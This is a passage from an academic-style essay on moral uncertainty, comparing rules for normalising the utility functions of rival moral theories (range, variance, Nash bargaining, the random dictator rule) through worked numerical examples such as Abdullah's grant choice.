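- The chance that an option appears in a decision does not depend on which other options appear.

The last three are assumptions of ignorance, and most real agents will violate them. Someone who is already 60% utilitarian has a good idea of which options S favours. Options also tend to come in related groups, since you can't have the option of breaking a promise without also having the option of keeping it. The assumptions better describe a neutral starting point. Calculations of voting power similarly treat all possible election results as equally likely, though nobody thinks they are. The assumptions help show whether a rule has a built-in bias, but not how much influence each theory will have on a particular person's decisions.

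Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that variance is the best of these rules because it is the only one that both arguments can support. The voting argument supports it better. Once theories specify how much better one option is than another, it would be odd to count only how often a theory prevails, regardless of how much it gains. The distance argument depends more heavily on a choice of measure that the principle of equal say does not settle.

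### The case for range

Economists have arrived at range normalisation from a different starting point. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a society whose members all rank lotteries by expected utility. He showed that if society does the same, and respects every preference that its members share, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. His theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying a member's weight by some number has the same effect as multiplying their utility function by it, so choosing the weights is the same problem that the morally uncertain agent faces.

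In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive a rule from weaker versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of plausible conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, prevents the social ranking of two options from depending on what people think of any others. Dhillon and Mertens mainly relax this condition so that the strength of people's preferences can count. The only rule that then satisfies all their axioms is relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utilities to run from zero to one and adds them up.

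Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist Pearce to show why Arrow's condition is too strict. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. If we look only at how the children rank x and y, x wins by four to one. To see that this is wrong, we need to compare the strength of each child's preference between x and y with the strength of other preferences, such as the preference for having 1,001 toys over dying. The example is a good reason to take other options into account, but it doesn't show whether to use only the best and worst of them or the whole distribution.

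The axioms in Börgers and Choo (2017), *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, make that choice easier to see. They look at how a social planner trades off one person's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst against another person's chance of getting his. Besides respecting unanimous preferences, the planner has to meet three conditions:

- *Separability*: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on their own preferences.
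- *Invariance*: the rate stays the same when someone changes her view of a redundant option, meaning one that everybody regards as equivalent to the same lottery over other options, provided that it stays redundant.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person has which preferences.

With at least three people, the first condition makes each person's weight depend only on her own preferences, so the normalisation is individual. Invariance then keeps her weight on the zero-one scale the same whatever those preferences are. The proof changes one utility function into any other by moving the value of one option at a time, always keeping some other option at 1 and another at 0. At each step, the option that moves can be redundant, so the weight can't change. Finally, anonymity makes everyone's weight the same. The theorem doesn't cover people with identical preferences, and it needs more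 than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo don't recommend the rule. They say they are describing what a planner's choices would reveal, and that whether the axioms are morally attractive is irrelevant to their purpose.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a much shorter derivation. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's, requiring society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. If switching lotteries would gain the first person d in utility and lose the second person d, then w₁·d − w₂·d must be 0, so their weights must be equal.

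The derivation leads to range normalisation because Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference on the zero-one scale. If they measured it in standard deviations, the same proof would lead to variance normalisation. They call their measure a normative judgement. It treats everyone as equally capable of wellbeing, which the economist Lionel Robbins defended in 1938 as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. This is a natural way to treat people, but it is less clear why we should treat theories this way, since nobody owes a theory equal treatment.

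Invariance is the premise that divides the two camps. All six rules satisfy separability, because each scale depends on one function alone, and anonymity, because they apply the same formula to every function. Only range satisfies invariance. Adding a fifth option, E, to the four-option example, with a value of 0 on u and −16 on v, shows how the others can fail. D is worth 0 on both functions, so on both it is equivalent to a lottery with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of E. If v's value for D falls to −6, D becomes equivalent on both functions to an even chance of B or E. The range of v is still 20, but its standard deviation falls from about 8.62 to 8.16. Under variance normalisation, the credence in u needed to choose A over B therefore rises from 18.5% to 19.4%, so an agent with 19% credence in u would switch from A to B, although neither option has changed.

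Peitler and Schlag's axioms are stricter still, because they count an option as irrelevant even if different functions match it to different lotteries. In the original four-option example, D is as good as B on u and as good as A on v, so the axioms imply that removing it should make no difference. But under variance normalisation, removing D lowers the threshold from 20.7% to 17.9%, and an agent with 20% credence in u switches from B to A.

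Börgers and Choo report Dhillon and Mertens's defence of invariance. Changing the value of a redundant option doesn't change which combinations of expected utilities are possible, so it shouldn't affect the decision if those combinations are all that matters.

Supporters of equal say can reply that D is redundant only when B and E are also available. If the agent might have to choose between A and D alone, v's value for D affects how much is at stake, according to v, in the decisions she might face. The voting argument accounts for this by weighting each pair of options by how likely it is to come up. This reply has little force for someone who faces a single decision and can choose any lottery over its options, and range is the natural choice there. It is stronger for someone who wants one scale for many different decisions, but she then has to specify which options she might face and how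 likely each is.

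## The options over which the scale is set

Every normalisation rule measures a utility function over a set of options, so an agent who has chosen a rule must also choose the set. Range normalisation needs only the set. The other five rules also need a weighting, which divides a total weight of 1 among the options, because averages and deviations depend on how much each value counts. The four-option example gave A, B, C and D a quarter each. Suppose the agent instead gives C, the disaster on v, a weight of 1% and divides the rest equally. Under variance normalisation, she should then choose A over B only if her credence in u is above 42.6%, up from 20.7% with equal weights. Under range normalisation, the threshold stays at 16.7%.

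### One scale per decision, or one for all of them

A *narrow* normalisation, such as Lockhart's principle, rescales every theory in each decision, using only the options available at the time. A *broad* normalisation uses a single scale for all the decisions the agent might face. (Both terms come from Amartya Sen.) Sepielli suggested building a broad scale by measuring each theory over all conceivable options, but on many moral views the value of an option depends on what else the agent could have done, so an option considered apart from its menu of alternatives may have no definite value. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* avoids this problem by measuring each theory menu by menu. For example, the agent finds the range of a theory within every menu she might face, then averages these ranges, weighting each by the probability of its menu.

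Armstrong's options are all the deterministic policies (those that never choose at random). The range over these policies equals the broad range if the agent will know which situation she is in before she acts and her actions don't affect which situation that is. The best policy then takes the best option in each situation and the worst policy takes the worst, so the range over policies is the probability-weighted average of the ranges within the situations. For variance, the two approaches give different results, and the difference matters.

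The main formal argument against narrow rules uses three options and three theories.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule rescales every theory's gap between them to the same size, so all that matters is which option each theory favours. The agent therefore chooses the option with more credence behind it. Between A and B, theories R and T favour B, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between B and C, theories R and S favour C, which also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between A and C, only R favours C, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent's choices form a cycle.

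A single scale over all three options removes the cycle. Each theory has the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so any of the six rules gives all three theories the same scale, and the agent can add up the numbers in the table as they stand. C scores 1.1, B scores 1.0 and A scores 0.9. This ranking agrees with the narrow verdicts on the first two pairs. It reverses the third because the gap between A and C is 2 on R but only 1 on S and T, and the narrow rule had shrunk R's gap to match the others.

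Under a narrow rule, the agent also chooses C when all three options are available. If B then becomes unavailable, she switches to A, although she was never going to choose B.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the cycle as a reason to reject narrow rules, though perhaps not a decisive one. Their more important reason is that some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian. A narrow rule can't reflect this difference, because it makes each decision equally important on every theory that isn't indifferent between the options.

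MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, with a third author. Published the same year, it tentatively prefers the narrow version, partly for a practical reason. To use a broad scale, an agent has to know roughly where an option falls among everything she might ever face, and MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this. The article had conceded the difficulty but replied that it was giving a criterion of what is correct, which need not be easy to apply. As for stakes, the book uses normalisation only for theories that can't be compared, and for such theories there is no fact about which has more at stake.

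That reply doesn't fully meet the objection. Within R, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B, whether or not anyone can compare R with S. A narrow rule discards this information. An agent who cares how much better one option is than another according to a single theory can therefore object to narrow rules without assuming anything about comparisons between theories.

MacAskill and colleagues also doubt in the book that cyclical choices do any harm. The traditional worry is that someone could exploit the agent by getting her to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for a slightly worse version of A. They cite Arif Ahmed's argument that agents with such preferences can avoid the trap. Gustafsson replies that a very modest amount of reasoning backwards from the final choice defeats Ahmed's defence. Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory, that it can lead to plans every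 theory ranks lower than some alternative, also applies to narrow rules.

A broad scale also has a drawback, because it depends on which menus the agent expects. Suppose she will only ever face two of the three options at a time, and uses the expected range. If all three pairs are equally likely, each theory has an expected range of 4/3 and the ranking is C, B, A as before. But the more often she expects to choose between A and C, the larger R's expected range becomes, and the less weight R gets. If the other two pairs are equally likely, A ranks above C once the probability of the A and C pair passes 60%. Her ranking at any given moment still has no cycles, but two people who agree about ethics and face the same choice could disagree about what to do because they expect different choices on other days.

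Even a broad scale lets stakes vary only from one decision to the next. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines an agent divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. It seems that she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence, and Baker concludes that this makes the agent entirely insensitive to stakes. That is true of narrow rules. Under a broad rule, Singer's view could still prevail in emergencies and give way on quiet evenings, but on average it would have no more influence than Dudeism.

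### Copies and irrelevant details

Choosing the set is also difficult because the same situation can often be described as containing more or fewer options. In a trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch. If the switch moves both left and right with the same result, flicking it may count as one option or two, but her decision shouldn't depend on which.

Under five of the six rules, adding a copy of an option can change the credence in u at which A beats B. If we add to the four-option example a second way of bringing about the same disaster as C, also worth 1 on u and −16 on v, then with equal weights that credence changes as follows.

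| Rule | Four options | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-min | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Range | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Variance | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| Mean difference | 21.1% | 17.6% |
| Mean-max | 22.2% | 14.3% |
| Median deviation | 28.6% | 18.2% |

When the new option is added, an agent with 20% credence in u switches from B to A under each of the last four rules. A and B have not changed, and under every theory she takes seriously, the new option is equivalent to one she already had and would never have chosen.

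Adding a copy of an option does not affect range normalisation, because the copy cannot be better than the best option or worse than the worst. Armstrong calls this property *cloning indifference* and lists it among the axioms in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*. The list also includes two axioms about irrelevant information, which are a problem for a different group of rules.

Suppose an agent will find herself in one of two equally likely situations. In the first she chooses between W, worth 1 on u and 0 on v, and X, worth 0 on u and 1 on v. In the second she chooses between Y and Z, which are equally good on u but worth 1 and 0 respectively on v. Across her four possible policies, expected value varies by up to 0.5 on u and up to 1 on v, so under range normalisation she should choose W if her credence in u is above 33.3%. The standard deviations are 0.25 for u and about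 0.354 for v, so under variance normalisation the threshold is 41.4%.

Now suppose that in the second situation she will also notice whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected. The two colours are equally likely, and the colour doesn't affect the value of any outcome on either theory. She can make her choice between Y and Z depend on the colour, which gives her eight policies. The range of v remains 1, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.306 and the variance threshold rises to 44.9%, so an agent with 43% credence in u switches from W to X. Under mean difference the threshold moves from 40% to 42.1%. Noticing more such details would bring the variance threshold ever closer to 50%, where it would be if the second situation didn't exist.

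This happens because a randomly drawn policy makes a separate random choice for each colour of starlight, and these choices tend to cancel out, just as the average of many coin tosses varies less than a single toss. A situation with probability P contributes P² times its own variance to the variance over policies. Splitting a situation of probability 1/2 into two of probability 1/4 therefore reduces the multiplier from 1/4 to 2 × 1/16, or 1/8.

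Armstrong considers this a serious failing, since an agent who used such a rule could never set aside irrelevant facts and think only about the relevant ones. But the problem comes from applying variance to whole policies. The broad rule of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord averages the variances within menus, so a situation with probability P contributes P times its variance, and splitting it into two halves doesn't change the total. Under this rule, the threshold in this example is 41.4% both before and after the agent notices the star.

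Armstrong published two tables of the properties of five of these rules (he left out median deviation). Combined, they look like this.

| Property | Range | Mean-max | Mean-min | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale for u and −u | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by copies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Unaffected by an irrelevant detail, when nothing else could happen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
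| Unaffected by an irrelevant detail, when something else could happen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The two posts differ over the last two rows. One post has a single test for irrelevant details, involving three possible worlds, and variance fails it. The other has a weak axiom, for cases in which the irrelevant detail is the only thing left to observe, and a strong axiom, for cases in which other observations are possible. Variance satisfies the weak axiom. If the second situation above were the agent's whole future, splitting it in half would divide every function's standard deviation by the square root of 2, which would not affect the decision because the reduction is the same for all the functions. The split would reduce mean difference by different proportions for different functions, by a quarter for a function whose two values are equally common and by almost nothing for a function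 that gives one option among thousands a high value and the rest 0.

Range passes every test because it depends only on a function's best and worst values. Negating the function swaps those values, copying an option leaves both unchanged, and the agent can put together its best and worst policies one situation at a time, however finely it divides the situations. Armstrong finds the rule crude and was surprised that it did so well. But the tests only cover redescriptions of the same possibilities, so passing them is less impressive than it appears. Range is still extremely sensitive to whether the set includes one new option that is better or worse than everything else, which is how Sophie's absolutism outweighed the lives of her family.

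### A weighting from before all evidence

The natural solution to the problem of copies is to give each option a weight. If the agent learns that an option is really two options, she can divide its weight between them. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. If one option is split in two and each half counts as a full option, the variances rise to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. If the two halves share the original weight, equally or not, both variances stay at 54. Armstrong similarly concedes that ignoring the cloning axiom becomes more reasonable once the options are weighted.

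Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose taking the weights from the agent's *fundamental prior*, the credences she would have before taking any evidence into account. These never change. Her current credences about which options she will have change whenever she learns something or makes a decision, and a scale based on them would change too. She might then find that she ought to choose an option while knowing that, once she had chosen it, she would wish she had chosen another. On a subjective view of probability, the fundamental prior is a brute fact about her psychology, while on an objective view rationality constrains what it can be.

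Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now could depend on the priors she once had. He also cites Pivato's 2021 review of *Moral Uncertainty*, which complains that the weighting has no motivation beyond the theory's need for it. His most specific objection is that dividing weights handles only one kind of copy. If an agent realises that flicking the switch covers two movements, the weights of the two movements add up to the original weight. But if she gains a second switch that does the same thing as the first, it is an additional option with its own prior weight, so the two switches together weigh more than the first did alone. In the four-option example, if the second way of causing the disaster is a real addition and has the same prior weight as each of the others, the thresholds are again those in the right-hand column.

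As Gustafsson presents it, this last objection works only against narrow rules. On a broad scale, the prior already covers the second switch, whether or not it is available today, so its arrival doesn't change the scale. But a broad rule replaces the question of how to count options with the question of how to weigh them, which is no easier to answer. The rule needs a weight, set in advance, for disasters that can come about in many ways, and the proposal offers no guidance on this beyond the agent's prior.

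Armstrong raises the same question in *Best utility normalisation method to date* when he asks what a random policy would be. Suppose an agent acts by typing, and one option takes a single character while another takes two. Typing at random would select the first far more often, and it is hard to see why that should affect how the agent balances its values. Or suppose one action leads to a further choice among twenty, and the alternative leads to none. The first action has 20/21 of the weight if we count policies, but half if we count actions. For a function that assigns 1 to the alternative and 0 to everything else, the mean-max scale is 20/21 if we count policies and 1/2 if we count actions, so the function has nearly twice as much influence when we count actions.

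Armstrong's axiom of *symmetry* makes the labels and inner workings of policies irrelevant, which would give all policies equal weight. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* rejects the axiom because real policies consist of separate responses to separate observations, and arbitrary reshuffling destroys this structure. An agent would need this structure to recognise that the colour of the starlight is irrelevant.

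### Theories with no best option

According to total utilitarianism, any world with happy people could be improved by adding more of them, and any bad world could be made worse. If the set contains every conceivable option, the theory has no best or worst one, so range, mean-max and mean-min can't give it a scale. Some decision theorists hold that rational utility functions have upper and lower limits, but Baker argues that such limits won't help a morally uncertain person, because she can't rule out every moral theory that lacks them.

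MacAskill and colleagues count it as an advantage of variance that it can handle many unbounded theories, provided the weights fall quickly enough as the values grow. Whether it can handle a given theory is sensitive to how quickly they fall. An example is an endless series of options worth 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where each option has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before.

| Each weight, compared with the one before | Average value | Standard deviation |
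|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Infinite | Undefined |
| 1/3 | 4 | Infinite |
| 1/4.1 | About 2.95 | About 10.7 |
| 1/5 | About 2.67 | About 2.98 |

In the second row, variance normalisation would divide the theory's values by infinity, leaving it with no influence. Mean difference and median deviation would still work because they need only a finite average, so here they do better than variance, the rule their inventors prefer. Variance normalisation can be unstable even when the variance is finite. In the last two rows, a small change in the rate at which the weights fall more than triples the standard deviation and reduces the theory's influence in proportion. Almost all of that change comes from options far along the series that the agent will never encounter. Baker adds that total utilitarianism assigns infinite value to a world with infinitely many equally happy people. If such an option has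 any positive weight, the average is infinite too, and none of the six rules can produce a usable scale.

Armstrong's policies avoid these problems. A finite set of policies always has a best and a worst member, provided their expected values are finite, and worlds that the agent could never bring about don't affect the scale. One reason for this restriction, given by the commenter quoted above, is that nobody should be able to shift the balance between two theories by adding impossible outcomes that are wonderful or terrible on only one of them. However, the restriction makes the scale depend on what the agent can achieve, which she may badly misjudge.

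### Learning the size of the universe

Wei Dai raised this difficulty with Armstrong in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date*. He was criticising a collective rule, but the problem affects any scale that an agent fixes in advance. Suppose she normalises while unsure how many lives the universe can support, and then finds out. If the number is larger than she expected, she will put almost all her effort into total utilitarianism, and if it is smaller, almost none.

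For example, the agent might think there is a 99% chance that the universe is small and a 1% chance that it has room for a million times as many lives. Once she learns which is true, she must devote herself to either the total view's project or a rival view's. On the total view, its project is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000,000 in a large one. On the rival view, the rival project is worth 1 in either. Over her policies, the total view therefore has a range of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,001, and the rival view has a range of 1.

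Dividing the total view's numbers by 10,001 makes its project worth about 100 in a large universe and 0.0001 in a small one. The rival project is worth 1 in both. If the universe turns out to be large, she should follow the total view as long as her credence in it is above 1%, but if it turns out to be small, her credence must be above 99.99%.

Before she knew which universe she lived in, this arrangement would have looked good for both views. The total view has less influence in the small universe, where it has little to gain, and more in the large one, where it has a great deal to gain. But once she discovers that she lives in the small universe, the total view has almost no influence on what she does, even if she still thinks it quite likely to be true. Gustafsson objects to scales of this kind because he holds that options an agent can no longer reach should make no difference to what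 she ought to choose. Under this scale, the large universe still affects her decisions after she has learned that it doesn't exist.

She could normalise again after the discovery, but then her scale would change with each new piece of evidence, and plans she made under one scale would look wrong under the next. Armstrong tried a different fix, which he called *stratifying*. The agent divides a function by a separate number for each size the universe might have, instead of by one number that averages over all the sizes. In the example, she would divide the total view's values by 1 in the small universe and by 1,000,000 in the large one. The project is then worth 1 in both, and the total view has the same influence whatever she learns.

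Armstrong recognised that this doesn't merely rescale the function, because the average of quotients with different divisors is not the quotient of the averages. Suppose she must choose between two plans before she learns the universe's size. One completes the total view's project only if the universe is small, and the other only if it is large. Before stratifying, the total view values the first plan at 0.99 and the second at 10,000. After stratifying, they are worth 0.99 and 0.01. The preference has reversed, so the stratified function belongs to a different utility class and no longer represents total utilitarianism. As Armstrong noted, it gives that theory less weight in large universes and more in small ones. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement and left the question open.

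Stratifying is narrow normalisation applied to states of the world, and it loses the same information that the narrow rules lost in the case of R, S and T. A better choice of divisor can't solve the problem either, because any positive rescaling of the total view keeps its project a million times more valuable in the large universe than in the small one, while the rival project is worth the same in both. The agent can choose the universe size at which the two views are evenly matched, but she can't make them evenly matched in both universes without changing what one of them values.

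## Rules that look at all the utility functions together

Under most individual rules, an option that the agent would never choose can still change her choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a case in which this is hard to accept. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. The first offers cash transfers to poor communities, the second would print leaflets promoting veganism, the third would try to eradicate a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and the fourth would look for migraine drugs by injecting rats with random chemicals. Abdullah divides his credence between u, a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures, and v, one that counts only humans.

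| Grant | u (all species) | v (humans only) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease control | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has 50% credence in each theory. Range normalisation over all four grants divides u by 70 and v by 10, and cash transfers beat disease control by 0.571 to 0.557. If the rat researchers had never applied, the range of u would be 10, and disease control would win with a score of 1.2, against 1 for each of the other grants. But the rat experiments are no better than any other grant on either theory, so it seems Abdullah should be able to ignore them.

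Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that he can do so by measuring the spread of each function only along the *Pareto boundary*, which consists of the options that cannot be improved on for one function without loss to another. To find the boundary he has to look at both functions together, so the resulting normalisation is collective. In general, a collective rule gives option A the score

p₁u₁(A)/s₁ + … + pₙuₙ(A)/sₙ

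where each scale sᵢ may depend on all the functions u₁ to uₙ and all the credences p₁ to pₙ.

The extra information shows where the functions conflict. If Abdullah follows v and funds cash transfers, he gives up 10 units of u compared with funding the leaflets. He can't work out this loss from the list of u's values alone, because the list doesn't show which value belongs to the grant that scores highest on v.

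### Bargaining solutions as choices of weights

Economists have studied a similar problem in bargaining, where several people can all gain from a deal but disagree about which deal to make. Their solutions start from a *disagreement point*, which is what each person gets if there is no deal. John Nash's solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt it to moral uncertainty by using credences as exponents, so the agent picks the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

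(u − dᵤ)ᵖ · (v − dᵥ)¹⁻ᵖ

where dᵤ and dᵥ are the values of the disagreement point. Doubling u and dᵤ multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice of units doesn't matter. Nor does it matter if the agent divides a theory into two identical copies that share its credence, because xᵃ·xᵇ is xᵃ⁺ᵇ.

Suppose the disagreement point is the lowest value each function takes on the Pareto boundary, which is 10 for u and 0 for v. Disease control then gains 5 on u and 9 on v. Cash transfers gain nothing on u and leaflets gain nothing on v, so the product of the gains is 0 for both. With equal credences, Abdullah should fund disease control, and no lottery does better.

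The Nash solution is also a normalisation. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, and the derivative of log x is 1/x. At the solution, an extra unit of u therefore counts for p divided by u's gain. So the Nash solution maximises a weighted sum in which each function is divided by its own gain from the deal, here 5 for u and 9 for v. On these scales disease control and leaflets both score 2, and cash transfers score 1.56. The tie shows that the weights don't always determine the choice, since leaflets also maximise the sum but don't maximise the product. The larger a function's gain from the deal, the less weight it gets, which is why the Nash solution tends towards compromise.

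The solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Here, the most each function could gain is 10. Disease control achieves 50% of this on u and 90% on v, but a lottery with a 5/7 chance of disease control and a 2/7 chance of leaflets achieves 64% on both. A weighted sum can choose this lottery only if disease control and leaflets tie, which requires a unit of u to count 1.8 times as much as a unit of v. The Nash solution implied the same ratio, although it chose a different outcome. The standard Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also does not use credences, so an agent who finds one theory much more likely than the other would need to modify it.

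Both solutions depend on the disagreement point. For people, it is often a matter of fact what will happen if talks fail. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, and with equal credences these give Abdullah different instructions under the Nash solution:

- If the point is the worst that each function does on the Pareto boundary, he funds disease control.
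- If it is the worst that each function does over all the grants, dᵤ falls to −50. Cash transfers then win, with gains of 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585, so the rat experiments affect the choice again.
- If it is the expected result of letting a randomly drawn theory decide, the point is 15 for u and 5 for v, and he should run a lottery with a 7/9 chance of disease control and a 2/9 chance of leaflets.

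The point could also come from outside the theories, for example from doing nothing or from doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the Nash solution is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. One reason is that it treats compromise and randomisation alike. Many people who are torn between helping the poor and helping animals want to divide their donations. The Nash solution can recommend this, but if value is proportional to money, it ranks dividing the money and tossing a coin for the whole amount equally, and few people who like to divide their donations would agree.

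Their other main objection concerns an agent called Jenny, who faces two independent decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory, and the two theories' values are listed in that order.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
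|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one choice among four plans, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she takes the decisions one at a time, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both. A weighted sum with a single pair of scales avoids this inconsistency, because the best plan consists of the best choice in each decision.

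### The random dictator rule

Armstrong's proposal in *Best utility normalisation method to date* keeps the weighted sum and uses the idea of a randomly chosen theory to set the scales. For each function uᵢ, let πᵢ be the policy that is best for it. The agent imagines drawing one function, with probabilities equal to her credences, and following its best policy. She then divides each function by the gap between its own best result and its expected result under this lottery:

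sᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ) − [p₁uᵢ(π₁) + … + pₙuᵢ(πₙ)]

She uses the lottery only to set the scales, without running it, and then picks the policy with the highest weighted sum. The gap is the expected loss, measured by uᵢ, from following the policy that is best under a randomly chosen utility function.

If Abdullah's credences are equal, he imagines a lottery with an even chance of leaflets or cash transfers. On u, the best grant is worth 20 and the lottery 15. On v, the best grant is worth 10 and the lottery 5. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both scales are 5. Disease control wins with a score of 2.4, against 2 each for leaflets and cash transfers.

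The rule revises mean-max to avoid the problems of measuring from a random policy. The rat experiments have no effect because neither function ranks them first. A second charity offering identical cash transfers has no effect either, because it changes neither the best value on each function nor the expected result of the lottery. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also changes nothing, provided they divide its credence between them.

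However, the rule needs a way to break ties. In the earlier four-option example, u gives A and C the same value, but C is very bad according to v. If the agent imagines following u by choosing A, she should choose A over B when her credence in u is above 50%. If she imagines choosing C, v's scale is five times larger and the threshold falls to 30.9%. Breaking ties in favour of the other functions would avoid this problem by excluding C.

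A commenter on the post raised a known defect of random dictatorship as a voting method: it never selects an option that is everyone's second choice. The normalisation can select such an option. Suppose an agent has five equally likely theories, each giving 1 to its own favourite, 0.5 to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. The lottery is worth 0.2 on every theory, so all five scales are 0.8. The shared second choice then scores 2.5 times as much as any favourite.

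### Why credence counts twice

With two functions, the weights have a simple form. Let p be the credence in u and q = 1 − p the credence in v. Write Lᵤ for what u loses when the agent follows v's best policy instead of u's own, and Lᵥ for what v loses in the opposite case. The lottery follows v with probability q, so the gap for u is q·Lᵤ. In the same way, the gap for v is p·Lᵥ. The score of an option is therefore

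p·u/(q·Lᵤ) + q·v/(p·Lᵥ)

Multiplying by pq, which doesn't affect the ranking, gives

p²·u/Lᵤ + q²·v/Lᵥ

The credences are now squared, because they enter once as the weights in the sum and again through the lottery. The lottery gives the likelier function a better expected result and so a smaller divisor. A function with 90% credence outweighs the other by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong describes the same effect with ten equally likely functions. If nine of them roughly agree, the lottery gives each of the nine a good expected result, so each gets a larger boost than the tenth.

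In a choice between only the two favourite policies, squaring makes no difference, since p² is greater than q² exactly when p is greater than q. The agent follows the likelier theory, as she would under My Favourite Theory. Squaring matters when a compromise is available. In Abdullah's case, both losses are 10. Without squaring, he would prefer disease control to leaflets until his credence in u reached 64.3%. Under the random dictator rule, he switches at 57.3%, so with 60% credence in u he funds the leaflets.

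Armstrong wasn't sure how serious this is. Functions with equal credence still get equal treatment, so the rule doesn't violate the principle of equal say. But if an agent's credences already express how likely she finds each theory, it is hard to see why a theory twice as likely should count four times as much.

He noted that the obvious ways to remove the double counting all break continuity, either as the credence in a function approaches zero or as two functions become the same. Two possible repairs show how. In both, Abdullah has 60% credence in u and 40% in v.

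He could draw each function with equal probability, whatever its credence. The gaps would then be Lᵤ/2 and Lᵥ/2, credence would count once, and he would choose disease control. Suppose he also gives a minuscule credence to a third theory that ranks the leaflets first. The lottery draws that theory with probability 1/3, so it now selects the leaflets with probability 2/3. The gap for u shrinks to 3.33 and the gap for v grows to 6.67, so u's relative weight doubles and he chooses the leaflets. He makes this choice however small the new credence is, but returns to disease control if it is zero.

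Alternatively, he could replace every credence with its square root, both in the sum and in the lottery. With two functions, the squaring then cancels the square roots, and he again chooses disease control. But if he divides u into two almost identical versions with 30% credence each, the square roots of their credences add up to 1.095, compared with 0.775 for the undivided u. The combined weight of the two versions is then three times that of v instead of one and a half times, so he chooses the leaflets. If the two versions become exactly the same and he merges them, he switches back to disease control.

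A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested measuring how far each utility function falls below its maximum under the policy the agent ends up following, then withdrew much of the case for this after noticing a sign error. A function that does well under that policy has a small gap, so it gains weight. The Nash solution gives such a function less weight, because it measures gains from the bottom.

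Measuring losses from the top causes another problem, arguably more serious than the double counting. Suppose Abdullah gives 1% credence to a view on which eradicating any organism is wrong, and divides the rest equally between u and v. The new view's utilities are 1 for leaflets, 0.99 for cash transfers and 0 for disease control. The lottery selects only leaflets or cash transfers, whose utilities on this view differ by just 0.01, so the view's gap is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Dividing by such a small number magnifies everything else the view implies, including its opposition to disease control. Leaflets now score 4.02 and disease control 2.38. Under range normalisation over the three serious grants, disease control would still win, by 1.19 to 1.

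If the view ranked leaflets and cash transfers exactly equal, its gap would be zero and the agent would have to divide by it. Armstrong says she should then choose among the policies that are best for that function, using the other functions to decide between them. He finds this tolerable because these policies include each function's best policy. But they need not include any compromise between those best policies, so a theory with 1% credence, or far less, can rule out every compromise.

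### Does it matter if a rule rewards lying?

If a rule responds to conflicts between functions, someone may be able to exploit it by misstating a function. Suppose Abdullah's two theories were two trustees, with 45% of the weight on u and 55% on v, and the rat experiments were not an option. If both trustees are honest, disease control wins under the range, variance and random dictator rules. If the trustee for v knows the other's values and claims that disease control is worth 5 to him instead of 9, cash transfers win under all three rules, and he gets 10 instead of 9.

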